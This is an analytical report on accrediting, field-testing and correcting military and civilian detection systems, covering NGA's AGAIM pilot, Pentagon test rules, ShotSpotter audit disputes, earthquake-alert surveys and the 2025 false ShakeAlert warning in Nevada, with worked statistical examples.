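In August 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot scheme for approving computer-vision models, called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). According to *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", so it is mainly a review of how a developer built and tested a model. Breaking Defense reported that Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, hoped the pilot would become a "pathfinder" for the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies.

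By reviewing a developer's test methods, NGA can discover that the developer split tiles at random, chose a threshold on the test images or never included a decoy, any of which would make a high score nearly worthless. NGA can also review the methods of developers whose data it can't collect itself. But a developer might run an excellent test and find that its model misses half the launchers, so accreditation also needs to require a minimum score if it is to mean that a model is accurate.

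NGA has not published such a threshold. MeriTalk (2025) described the scheme's criteria as covering accuracy, reliability and security compliance, which suggests that test results affect accreditation. Neither the test results nor their weight in the decision is public.

Whitworth announced that by May 2025 NGA had written criteria for a standard model card and accredited two models. NGA Maven used one, and another intelligence agency had developed the other. He didn't name the models or give their scores.

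According to the Department of Defense manual, a model card covers the model's intended use, its performance under relevant conditions and how testers measured that performance. NGA's own format may differ. Here is an invented card for the detector in the first table.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggesting images for an analyst to open |
| Not suitable for | Choosing targets without human review |
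| Sensor | Optical satellite images, pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres |
| Training data | Four regions, 2021 to 2024, few images with snow |
| Test data | Two other regions, 2025, 1,000 real vehicles |
| Recall | Open ground 95%, woodland edge 75%, snow 35% (plausible range 26% to 45%) |
| False alarms | 0.5% of ordinary sites, 20% of sites with lookalikes |
| Known weaknesses | Lorries carrying pipes, white nets |

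An officer searching snowy ground would learn from this card that the software misses about two vehicles in three there, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that no vehicles are present. A card that gave only "recall 85%" would suggest that it was strong evidence. The value of AGAIM's card to users therefore depends largely on whether it gives separate results for conditions such as snow and whether the people who receive alerts can read it.

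In 2026 NGA opened the scheme to industry on a larger scale. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported a campaign that invited companies to validate their computer-vision models in a 90-day process. Companies with accredited models could gain an advantage when competing for contracts. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that the campaign ran until 21 July.

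A contract advantage gives companies a good reason to take part, but also a reason to prepare for the review instead of improving the model. Ninety days can be enough to examine a developer's records and run a model on archived images, including images of snow, but is too short to follow the model through a winter or see how an enemy adapts to it.

The US standards agency NIST launched a more open programme in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have never seen and publishes the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first three tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't replace AGAIM. NGA couldn't publish all its results, because the details would show an enemy where to hide. But it could publish how many models it has examined and rejected, or the size of its tests,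 without revealing that snow or a certain type of net defeats a detector.

### Pentagon and UK test rules

The Pentagon separates developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults while they build a system, and operational testing checks whether typical users can do their jobs with it under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing and divides the data into four sets.

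| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
| Independent test | Estimating performance in operations | No |

The independent test set is the most important safeguard. It has to represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which would show whether the test is too easy.

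The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three, but neighbouring tiles from the same satellite image are different instances, so a tester could use them and still satisfy the wording. The demand for new kinds of examples should discourage this, but a rule that named regions and dates would be clearer.

Several other provisions deal with problems that a score for the model alone would miss:

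- Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, so test plans have to take this into account.
- Engineers often compress a model to run on a drone's small computer, and testers have to consider how compression affects it.
- Testers assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour, including when the system is outside the conditions it was designed for.
- Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its data.

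The manual requires programmes to choose measures such as precision and recall but lets each programme set the required values. That is sensible, since an earthquake warning and a strike need different thresholds, but it means that compliance alone doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature, so it doesn't cover the newer models that describe images in text. AGAIM may fill part of this gap. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that the pilot would address generative AI as well as traditional computer vision.

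Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, is less useful for designing a test than the American manual, which specifies which data to withhold and from whom. JSP 936 is clearer about who is accountable for the decision to use the system, and it requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. One of the five ethical principles it builds on is that AI systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Neither document sets a general pass mark for accuracy.

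### Faster accreditation or fuller testing?

The Pentagon's leaders now want AI in use much sooner. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, listed test, evaluation and certification among the areas where it wanted to remove "blockers". It argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and gave a new board the authority to waive requirements not set by law.

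NGA's leaders have expressed similar views. Whitworth wanted accreditation to be "swift and repeatable", unlike the Pentagon's slow process for authorising software. Chris Parrett, who runs the agency's new Rapid Capabilities Office, said it would have to "take a lot of risk in acquisition", according to SpaceNews' *NGA Rapid Capabilities Office to embrace speed and risk-taking* (2026).

Testing does delay the benefits of a better system. Suppose an agency's current detector has a recall of 0.8 and a new one 0.9, and ten launchers appear each week. During a 12-week test, the agency would miss 12 launchers that the new detector would have found. If testing is slow, a model can also be out of date by the time it is approved. The strategy instead proposes giving systems to operators, collecting feedback within days and updating the systems quickly. This could work well for faults that operators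 notice, such as the falling accuracy that led soldiers to switch off algorithms.

Relying on operational use to reveal faults works poorly when the faults are rare or hidden. A detector that never alerts on launchers under white nets produces no complaints, because nobody sees the launchers. Operators also can't learn safely from an error that leads to a strike on the wrong building. The recall of 0.9 in the example is a test result, so an agency that skips the test doesn't know whether waiting would lose it 12 launchers or keep it from using a worse detector.

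The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to do it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) on cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

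Those programmes include all kinds of weapons, and GAO found several reasons for the shorter list, so the figures don't measure how many AI systems escaped scrutiny. But a shorter list does make it less likely that someone outside a programme will notice a test set that is too small or too easy. GAO says the Pentagon plans to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of 2026. GAO had recommended more frequent testing throughout development.

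More frequent testing could partly meet both demands. An agency can run a new detector in "shadow mode", where it processes live images but sends no alerts, while analysts keep using the old one. This tests the new detector at realistic prevalence and in current conditions without putting anyone at risk. Testers can also compare the two detectors' outputs to find some of the targets the old one missed, though not those that both missed. If the results are good, the agency can, after a short review, let the new detector suggest images to analysts.

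Approving a detector's alerts to support a strike should take longer than approving them as suggestions for analysts. A mistaken suggestion takes up a few seconds of an analyst's time, so the agency can accept a test with a wide margin of error. For a strike that requires a 90% probability, a measured precision of 90% on 100 alerts isn't enough, because the true figure could be 83%. Even if 95 of the 100 alerts were right, the true figure could be about 89%. The agency would need to test more alerts or use a better detector, and it would need separate results for the terrain and season in which it plans to strike.

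## Confirming errors in the field

A detector that has passed its tests will still make mistakes in service, and its users will notice some of them. Their reports can also be wrong, because a user may have looked at the wrong building or arrived after the target had left. A reported error is confirmed once someone has checked it against ground truth, decided what kind of error it was and logged it.

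### From report to confirmed error

Take alert 4471, the "possible launcher" at the edge of a wood. Suppose a patrol reaches the site that afternoon and radios back that the vehicle is a lorry carrying steel pipes. The agency would then go through five steps:

1. The patrol files a report with the alert number, the time, its position and a photograph.
2. A reviewer who had no part in the alert checks the report against evidence the model didn't use. A launcher may have driven off and a lorry parked in its place, so the reviewer also looks for an image from the hours in between.
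3. The reviewer classifies the error. The software was right that a vehicle was there but wrong about its type, so this is a misidentification.
4. The reviewer logs the verdict with the evidence, the time, the model version and the conditions.
5. Engineers release the image for retraining with its corrected label, unless they have reserved it for testing.

The American company SoundThinking has a similar process for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. When a police force reports an error, the company opens a ticket, reviews the incident and chooses one of five outcomes, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023).

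| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| False positive | The company sent an alert, but there was no gunfire |
| False negative | The sensors picked up gunfire, but the company sent no alert |
| Missed | The system did not detect the gunfire |
| Mislocated | The alert was more than 25 metres from the gunfire |
| Not an error | The report was wrong, or the system isn't meant to detect such gunfire, for example indoors |

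Separating false negatives from missed incidents is useful because a false negative calls for better classification of sounds, while a missed incident may call for another microphone. But the company judges its own errors, and none of the five outcomes means "we can't tell".

### Measuring the verdicts

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Verdict rate | alerts judged right or wrong ÷ all alerts |
| Unresolved share | alerts without a verdict ÷ all alerts |
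| Reviewer agreement | alerts on which two reviewers agree ÷ alerts both have judged |
| Time to verdict | time of verdict − time of alert |

Unresolved alerts make precision uncertain. If reviewers find 600 of 1,000 alerts right and 100 wrong, and can't resolve the other 300, precision could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Dividing 600 by the 700 resolved alerts gives 86%, but that is a fair estimate only if the unresolved alerts are right about as often as the resolved ones. They often aren't, since an alert may be hard to resolve because there was nothing to find.

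Two reviewers will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each judges the same 100 alerts and calls 70 of them right. They agree on 80 alerts, but two people who gave out those verdicts at random would agree on 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement exceeded chance by only 0.22 out of a possible 0.42, a ratio of about 0.52. Agreement is little evidence that the reviewers are right if both make the same mistakes, just as it is for repeated looks by one detector.

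Time to verdict can also look shorter than it is if the agency leaves out unresolved alerts. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 40 get a verdict within a day, 20 take a month and 40 never get one. The median is under a day for the resolved alerts alone, but a month if the agency counts the unresolved ones as still waiting.

### Why complaints understate errors

Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts and its users complain about 50. The developer could report an accuracy of 95%. An auditor then picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, investigates each fully and finds that 30 were wrong, which suggests a precision of about 70%. If so, about 300 alerts were wrong and users reported at most one in six of them.

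The Wilson interval for the true precision in this audit is 60% to 78%, which corresponds to about 400 to 220 wrong alerts. Even the upper end is far below 95%.

Users may not report a wrong alert because they are busy or expect nothing to change. An analyst who dismisses a shadow labelled as a tank has solved the immediate problem and gains little by filling in a form. Other users never learn that an alert was wrong because they acted on it from a distance.

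Checking more alerts doesn't help if people choose the wrong ones to check. Verification bias arises when an alert's appearance affects how likely someone is to check it. The term comes from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a suspicious scan.

| Alerts | Total | Checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 200 | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Low-scoring | 800 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

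In this example, 200 of the 240 checked alerts were right, or 83%. But each checked low-scoring alert represents 20 low-scoring alerts, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 580 right (180 high-scoring and 400 low-scoring), or 58%. The plausible range is wide, from about 46% to 70%, because reviewers checked only 40 low-scoring alerts. They must also have picked those 40 at random, because weighting can't correct the estimate if they chose alerts that caught their attention.

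Checking alerts can't reveal misses, so auditors also have to sample sites where the software raised no alert. Suppose the 1,000 alerts came from a search of 10,000 sites, and 700 of them were right. The auditors visit 300 of the 9,000 sites without alerts at random and find vehicles at three of them, or 1%. That suggests about 90 misses in all and a recall of 700 ÷ 790, or 89%. Because three is such a small number, the true share of these sites with a vehicle could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, which puts recall between 73% and 96%, even if the 700 is exact. Rare misses are expensive to measure, which is probably why few agencies publish figures for them.

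### The dispute over gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter has drawn more public audits than most alert systems, and their results differ widely. Its microphones pick up a bang, software works out where it came from, and company staff listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police, ideally within 60 seconds. SoundThinking (2026) reported 200,876 alerts in 2025, so each percentage point of error means about 2,000 alerts a year.

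SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* reports 97% accuracy for 2019 to 2021 and a "customer-reported" false positive rate below 0.5%. Edgeworth, which SoundThinking hired to audit its figures, calculated 97.63% and 0.36% for 2022. In both calculations, an alert counts as correct unless a police force reports otherwise.

Edgeworth tested whether forces that rarely report errors were inflating the result. Removing them, or assuming that they had reported more errors, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. But the test compares police forces with one another, so it can't detect underreporting common to all of them. If every force reported only one in twenty false alerts, the test would still find little effect, and the real share of false alerts would be about 7%. End Police Surveillance's *Research Findings*, from a group campaigning against the system, argues that police in Chicago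 never complain to the company when they respond to an alert and find nothing. The ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System* adds that the company needs to keep the police happy because they are its customers.

City auditors start from what police find at the scene. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* gives the results for June 2023.

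| Police verdict | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Only 18% of the alerts received a verdict, so precision could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. The company's method counts nearly all the unconfirmed alerts as right, while its critics often count them as wrong. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a report by the Independent Institute, a think tank, which says that false-positive rates "consistently exceed 80 percent in major cities". The New York figures instead show that more than 80% of the alerts could not be confirmed by police.

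Another weakness of New York's contract was that its performance measure did not penalise false alarms. The score was alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + missed incidents + false negatives). In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to the 90% target.

The share of alerts backed by evidence also depends on whether alerts with no recorded outcome are counted. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021) reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9.1%. Excluding the more than 8,000 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

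#### What evidence at the scene can show

Recent studies give good reasons not to treat missing evidence as a false alarm. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) covers 18 months of alerts in a North Carolina city. Police opened an incident report after 17.8% of alerts with no matching emergency call, and after 18.0% of emergency calls about gunfire with no matching alert. Some callers do mistake fireworks for shots, but few people would conclude that all the calls without an incident report, about four-fifths of the total, were mistaken.

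Using more detailed police records, Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if officers had recorded any evidence, witness, victim, arrest or report. By that test, police confirmed 67.2% of alerts that came with an emergency call and 23.7% of those that didn't. The alerts without a call may include more false alarms, more single shots fired at night, which leave little evidence and wake fewer people, or both. Gettleman and Kendall couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they say their study can't assess ShotSpotter's accuracy.

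SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* reasonably objects that a shooting may leave no evidence, since revolvers don't eject casings. But it then describes 752 alerts without an emergency call as "occurrences of gunfire" that police would not otherwise have known about, even though an unconfirmed alert doesn't prove whether there was gunfire.

How thoroughly police search makes a large difference to how many alerts they confirm. *FY21*, by Mares, Murphy and Maier, evaluated the system in St. Louis with data up to September 2025. Two of the three work for the city's police. When officers found nothing at first, the department sometimes searched again, and 22% of these 16,729 repeat searches produced evidence. If the department had logged each case as closed after the first visit, 3,713 of these cases would have remained unconfirmed.

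However, the evaluation's headline confirmation rate of 28% for the whole city is wrong. It adds the 6% of all incidents that police initially confirmed to the 22% of follow-up searches that succeeded, although police followed up only about a quarter of alerts. Adding the numbers of confirmed cases gives 6,775 out of 50,371 incidents, or about 13%. In a district that joined the system in March 2025, where police followed up nearly every alert, the same calculation gives about 28%. The districts differ in other ways, but more searching is the obvious explanation for much of the gap.

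Staffing affects the result for the same reason. Signal Cleveland reported that a Cleveland State University study found ShotSpotter largely accurate, yet the "vast majority" of alerts led to no evidence. The university's *CSU Professors Kent and Lovell Release Co-Authored 185-Page ShotSpotter Report* says the study analysed 87,000 alerts and that a shortage of officers severely limited nearly every potential benefit.

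Arrests are an even weaker substitute for ground truth, because a gunman has usually left before the police arrive. Ramjee and Wong (2026), in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, report that of 5,853 alerts up to November 2022, 798 led police to a firearm and two led to an arrest. The city's police chief has been quoted as giving two different arrest totals for 2025, 78 at one meeting and 256 at another.

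The labels a police force uses can also change how many alerts count as false alarms. In the 2023 figures, New York's police kept "unconfirmed" separate from "unfounded". Police1 reported in 2026 that an alert with no video, ballistic evidence or reliable witness gets marked "unfounded". If that is the official practice and not just loose wording, the police are now recording unresolved alerts as false alarms.

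#### Estimating missed shootings

To estimate misses, researchers need shootings they know about from another source. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) found 52 shootings with a dead or wounded victim in the covered area. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of them, a recall of 50% with a plausible range of 37% to 63%, and people called the emergency number to report 50. System failures or human error caused eight of ShotSpotter's misses. The comparison favours the callers because calls are one of the main ways police learn of shootings, so a shooting that nobody reported might not be among the 52.

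In St. Louis, Mares and colleagues matched alerts to 94 of 144 outdoor homicides, or 65%. Homicides are a sensible choice because police usually know where and when they happened. But they aren't typical of gunfire, so the result may not apply to a single shot in an alley.

Installing a detector can also reduce the independent reports used to check it. University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a critical briefing, cites a study estimating that ShotSpotter reduced weekly emergency calls about gunfire in Detroit by 42.1%. Calls began to rise again the following year. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones have detected the gunfire, auditors lose some of their evidence about false alarms and misses.

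#### Listening to the recordings

Police staff in San José, California, listened to the recordings behind alerts from the city's gunshot detectors and decided, for most alerts, whether the sound was a gunshot. The City of San José's *Annual Data Usage Report for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) covers the periods before and after a recalibration in 2023.

| | Gunshot | Not a gunshot | Unknown |
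|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 67 | 42 | 20 |
| After | 115 | 9 | 17 |

The share judged to be real gunshots rose from 52% to 82%, and 86% of the year's alerts received a verdict, far more than in New York. But the listeners used the same recordings as the software, so both would mistake a firework that sounds exactly like a pistol for a gunshot. The city had also raised the system's confidence threshold from 85% to 90%, which tends to increase misses. The city did not calculate a miss rate, but it noted that the system had missed a shot fired directly beneath one of its sensors.

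A better test would combine two methods. Police could set off blanks and fireworks at recorded times and places, then check the system's detections and false alarms against those records. They could also choose a few hundred real alerts at random, search each site thoroughly in daylight, and have people listen to the sound without knowing how the software classified it. Some alerts would remain unresolved, but far fewer than 82%.

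### Asking people who received an earthquake alert

Google surveys people who receive its Android earthquake alerts. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of respondents felt shaking. The alert arrived before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%.

These three shares add up to 87%, so they don't match the 85% who felt shaking. The proportion of respondents warned in advance is 36% if the shares are of everyone who responded, or about 31% if they are of those who felt shaking. Either way, most respondents had no advance warning, even though the alerts were usually about real shaking. An 85% detection score would not show this, so asking about timing was a good decision.

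Stogaitis also reports that 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents found the alerts "very helpful", which is easy to confuse with the first 85% figure. Among people who felt nothing, 79% said the same. This helps show how much people mind unnecessary alerts, but it also means that satisfaction can't measure accuracy.

The system had sent 790 million alerts by then, or roughly 500 for every response. People who felt shaking probably have more reason to respond. Suppose half of all recipients felt shaking, and 10% of them respond, compared with 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 recipients, 50 who felt shaking and 10 who didn't would respond, so 83% of responses would report shaking.

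The survey also leaves out everyone who received no alert, including the people the system failed most seriously in the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, when it badly underestimated the magnitude. Others may have been unable to answer because they were dead, injured or without a connection. People who do answer may not remember whether the phone buzzed two seconds before the shaking or two seconds after. Google could check some of this by comparing the answers with readings from nearby seismometers, and by surveying a random sample of phones in the shaken area, whether or not they had received an alert.

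### Confirming ships at sea

Satellites can find ships that broadcast no identity, but someone has to confirm what they are. An analyst may find the ship in a second image, or a patrol boat or aircraft may go and look. SpaceWatch.Global reported in May 2026 that "Operation Night Watch", run by Starboard Maritime Intelligence with the Marshall Islands, had cut the time between detecting a vessel and verifying it from days to hours.

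At sea, a slow response can make it impossible to tell whether an alert was correct. A ship travelling at 12 knots could be anywhere within 36 nautical miles of where it was detected after three hours, and within 576 after two days, which makes the search area 256 times as large. A patrol that arrives late and finds no ship hasn't proved that the alert was false, so the log should record the detection as unresolved.

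Patrols can't check every detection. Suppose a coastguard receives 400 unidentified detections a month and can visit 20. If it visits the 20 clearest and finds 19 ships, it has learned little about the other 380. If it picks 20 at random and finds 14 ships, it can estimate that 70% of the month's detections are ships, with a plausible range of 48% to 85%. Six months of random visits with the same share of ships would narrow that range to between 61% and 77%.

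A coastguard could send most patrols to the most likely targets and reserve a few for the random sample, since sending all its boats to random points would let smugglers through. Alternatively, it could check the sample with additional satellite images, which cost less than a day at sea.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Engineers retrain a model on confirmed errors and successes, so bias in those verdicts can bias the next version.

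Reviewers who defer to the model are one source of bias. In the drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people accepted most of the wrong alerts they saw. Suppose 300 of 1,000 alerts are wrong, and reviewers who see the model's label first approve all the correct alerts and 40% of the wrong ones. The log will then list 820 alerts as correct, including 120 that are wrong. Precision will appear to be 82% instead of 70%, and about 15% of the "confirmed" examples will train the model to repeat its mistakes. If testers use the same log as ground truth, they will count those repeated mistakes as correct.

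An agency can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by hiding its label from some of them. If these blind reviewers reject 30% of alerts, and colleagues who see the label reject 18% of similar alerts, the difference of 12 percentage points is a rough measure of deference. The blind reviewers should also receive some images that caused no alert, or they will soon realise that every image contains something the model flagged as a target.

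Checking only high-scoring alerts can also leave gaps in the training data. Suppose launchers under nets usually score about 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. Nobody opens those images, so retraining adds more launchers in the open and none under nets. If engineers also label every unchecked image as empty, they train the model to treat netted launchers as background, and scores for those launchers may fall further. Precision in the log will stay high throughout. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring images and images with no detections would supply some of the missing examples, as well as the estimate of recall.

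An enemy can also corrupt the feedback without breaking into the agency's computers. It could drive lorries carrying pipes to the edge of the same wood every night for a month. Each lorry triggers an alert, and each time a patrol confirms that it was harmless. Every verdict is correct, but retraining on them may make the model stop flagging long cylinders beside a wood, and the enemy can then send a launcher. The enemy could also train the model to flag harmless objects by setting out inflatable decoys, which reviewers working from images may confirm as real launchers.

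An independent check of each report won't catch the lorries, because each report is correct. The agency has to look for patterns in the log, such as thirty similar errors from one place, and limit how much any one place, week or source can contribute to the training data. It also needs to reserve a set of images of real launchers, including some beside woods, and test every retrained version on them. If the new version raises fewer false alarms but misses launchers that the old one found, the engineers should keep it out of service and examine the latest batch of feedback.

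## How long corrections take

After an agency confirms an error, the software keeps making it until engineers install a fix. A detector that mistakes lorries carrying pipes for missile launchers 20 times a day will do so 3,600 times if the fix takes 180 days, but 120 times if it takes six. Withdrawing each wrong alert is a separate job, so agencies need to measure both how long the fix takes and how long each withdrawal takes.

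| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cancellation time | time of withdrawal − time of the wrong alert |
| Correction time | time a tested fix enters service − time the error first occurred |

An agency can be quick to delete a false report but slow to fix the error that caused it. USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* lists serious mistakes in the agency's ordinary earthquake reports, which are separate from ShakeAlert warnings. On 14 August 2012, waves from a deep earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia, crossed northern California, and the software there wrongly reported them as three local earthquakes of magnitude 5.1. A seismologist cancelled all three reports within 12 minutes. In May 2015 the same network made the same kind of mistake on two consecutive days, after earthquakes off Alaska and Japan. Staff again deleted the false reports quickly, but the underlying error had persisted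 for more than 33 months.

The USGS promised changes after the 2015 reports. In March 2020 another distant earthquake produced a false report of an earthquake in northern California. It reached the public only because an analyst released it by accident, so the automatic screening had probably improved by then.

### The stages of a correction

Correction time covers eight stages. The table gives invented durations for the pipe-lorry error.

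| Stage | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone realises that an alert was wrong | 40 |
| Confirming | A reviewer checks it against ground truth | 10 |
| Diagnosing | Engineers find out why the model made the mistake | 15 |
| Collecting data | The agency gathers and labels images of pipe lorries | 35 |
| Retraining | Engineers train a new version | 5 |
| Retesting | Testers check the new version on old and new cases | 15 |
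| Approving | An official allows it into service | 45 |
| Installing | Every unit receives the new version | 15 |
| **Total** | | **180** |

Cutting retraining from five days to one would shorten the whole correction only from 180 days to 176, though the supplier could advertise a fivefold improvement. Halving the time spent on noticing and approving would save more than 42 days without any new technology. An agency that records only the total time can't tell which stage is causing the delay.

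Correction time should be measured from the first time the error occurred, which may be well before the first complaint. Engineers can search old alerts for earlier cases of the same mistake. If a patrol reports on 1 June that the system misidentified a pipe lorry, and the search finds similar errors going back to 1 March, the correction time is already 92 days.

A correction can also stall at a late stage. If the press accounts of the Minab school strike are right, an analyst noted changes at the site seven years before the strike, but nobody corrected the main targeting database.

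### Why the median isn't enough

The USGS list gives approximate withdrawal times for nine false or badly wrong reports between 2010 and 2015. The agency or its partners took a median of about 12 minutes to withdraw a report. The fastest withdrawal took four minutes, but one took at least 35.

In the two slowest cases, a member of staff reviewed the false report and approved it before anyone realised the mistake. One was a Utah earthquake that never happened, and the other was a real earthquake off Oregon that software had placed near the Californian coast. The median reflects cases in which the first reviewer was right, so an agency that looked only at the median would miss those in which human review lengthened the delay.

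The median correction time can be even more misleading when errors keep repeating. Suppose an agency logs 20 types of error. It fixes 12 of them in 10 days each and four in 200 days each, and the last four are still open after 300 days. The median is 10 days, whether or not the agency counts the open errors. If each type causes one wrong alert a day until it is fixed, the 12 types fixed quickly cause 120 wrong alerts and the other eight cause 2,000, or 94% of the total.

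The agency should therefore also report the 90th percentile of correction times, the number of open errors and their ages. Here the 90th percentile is more than 300 days, because more than a tenth of the errors are still open. The agency should also reopen the original case if an error returns after a fix. Otherwise, engineers could log three quick corrections for one problem they never solved.

### The false earthquake near Carson City

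People noticed almost immediately that ShakeAlert's magnitude 5.9 warning of 4 December 2025 was false, so nearly all of the time taken to correct it passed after they noticed.

The software had mistaken bad data from five seismometers for an earthquake. According to the USGS, a communications fault between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centres affected three of them. Local noise triggered one station in a town. Such noise is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. Phones received the alert through the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and their own operating systems.

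The first message went out at 8:07:09 a.m. Pacific time, according to ShakeAlert's log, although the USGS later gave the time as 8:06. The software predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after the message and light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds. A cancellation could therefore only let people stop taking cover and keep others from passing on the false report.

#### How long the cancellation took

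Press reports give very different times for how long the USGS took to cancel its false Nevada earthquake alert. KION (2025), carrying a CBS report, said that the agency cancelled it "several minutes later". The Watchers' *False M5.9 earthquake alert near Dayton, Nevada caused by automated detection error* (2025) says that the event stayed in public data feeds for several minutes. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* (2025) puts the cancellation roughly an hour after the alert, but also says that the information disappeared from the USGS website within moments.

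Most of the disagreement goes away if we count deleting the event and announcing the deletion as separate steps. ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, told FOX 5 DC that staff, who are on watch around the clock, checked the data when the alert went out and removed the event from the web pages. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) puts the agency's public statement on X at 8:45.

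| Step | Pacific time | Time since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 8:07:09 | 0 |
| USGS deletes the event from its website and feeds | Exact time not published | Several minutes |
| USGS announces on X that the alerts are cancelled | 8:45 | About 38 minutes |
| Berkeley's seismology team posts its own statement | 9:55 | About 1 hour 48 minutes |

The best estimate is therefore that correcting the data took several minutes and announcing the error publicly took about 38 minutes. The figure of roughly an hour fits neither, and may be a loose description of the post at 8:45. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* gives the time of the Berkeley statement and reports that at least one television station had already broadcast news of the earthquake, which deleting the event from a database would not undo.

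#### Investigation and fixes

The explanation for the false alert changed within a week. On the day of the alert, USGS officials told KQED that at least four stations had detected ground motion, that they did not know what had caused the shaking, and that they were considering sending a team into the field. A week later, scientists suspected the equipment instead. Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that, according to preliminary findings, a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab told Graff that the station had created problems with data transmission and that the alert system should have discarded the bad data but did not.

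By then, operators had temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert to prevent a repeat. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the USGS to ask what had caused the alert, what safeguards existed and whether the agency was considering more checks. A spokesman for the Department of the Interior, which oversees the USGS, told Graff on 12 December that the cause was purely technical and had been "addressed quickly" by experts.

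That was a fair description of the cancellation and the temporary fix, but the correction was still unfinished. On 13 January 2026, 40 days after the alert, the USGS said it was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers. It gave no completion date, so the January account shows only that the correction would take at least 40 days.

Repairing the five stations would not be enough. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, says about 30% of stations need maintenance in an average month. Much of this is minor, such as a software update, but some stations have severed cables or broken solar panels. With more than a thousand stations in California alone, some will always be faulty, and the software has to cope with several failing together.

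In March 2026 the USGS's automatic system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). They set off no loud phone alarms. An auditor would need to know their cause before counting them as a repeat of the December error. If bad data from faulty communications caused both, the correction time should still be counted from December. If not, it should be counted separately for the March errors, starting in March.

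### Telling the people who received the alert

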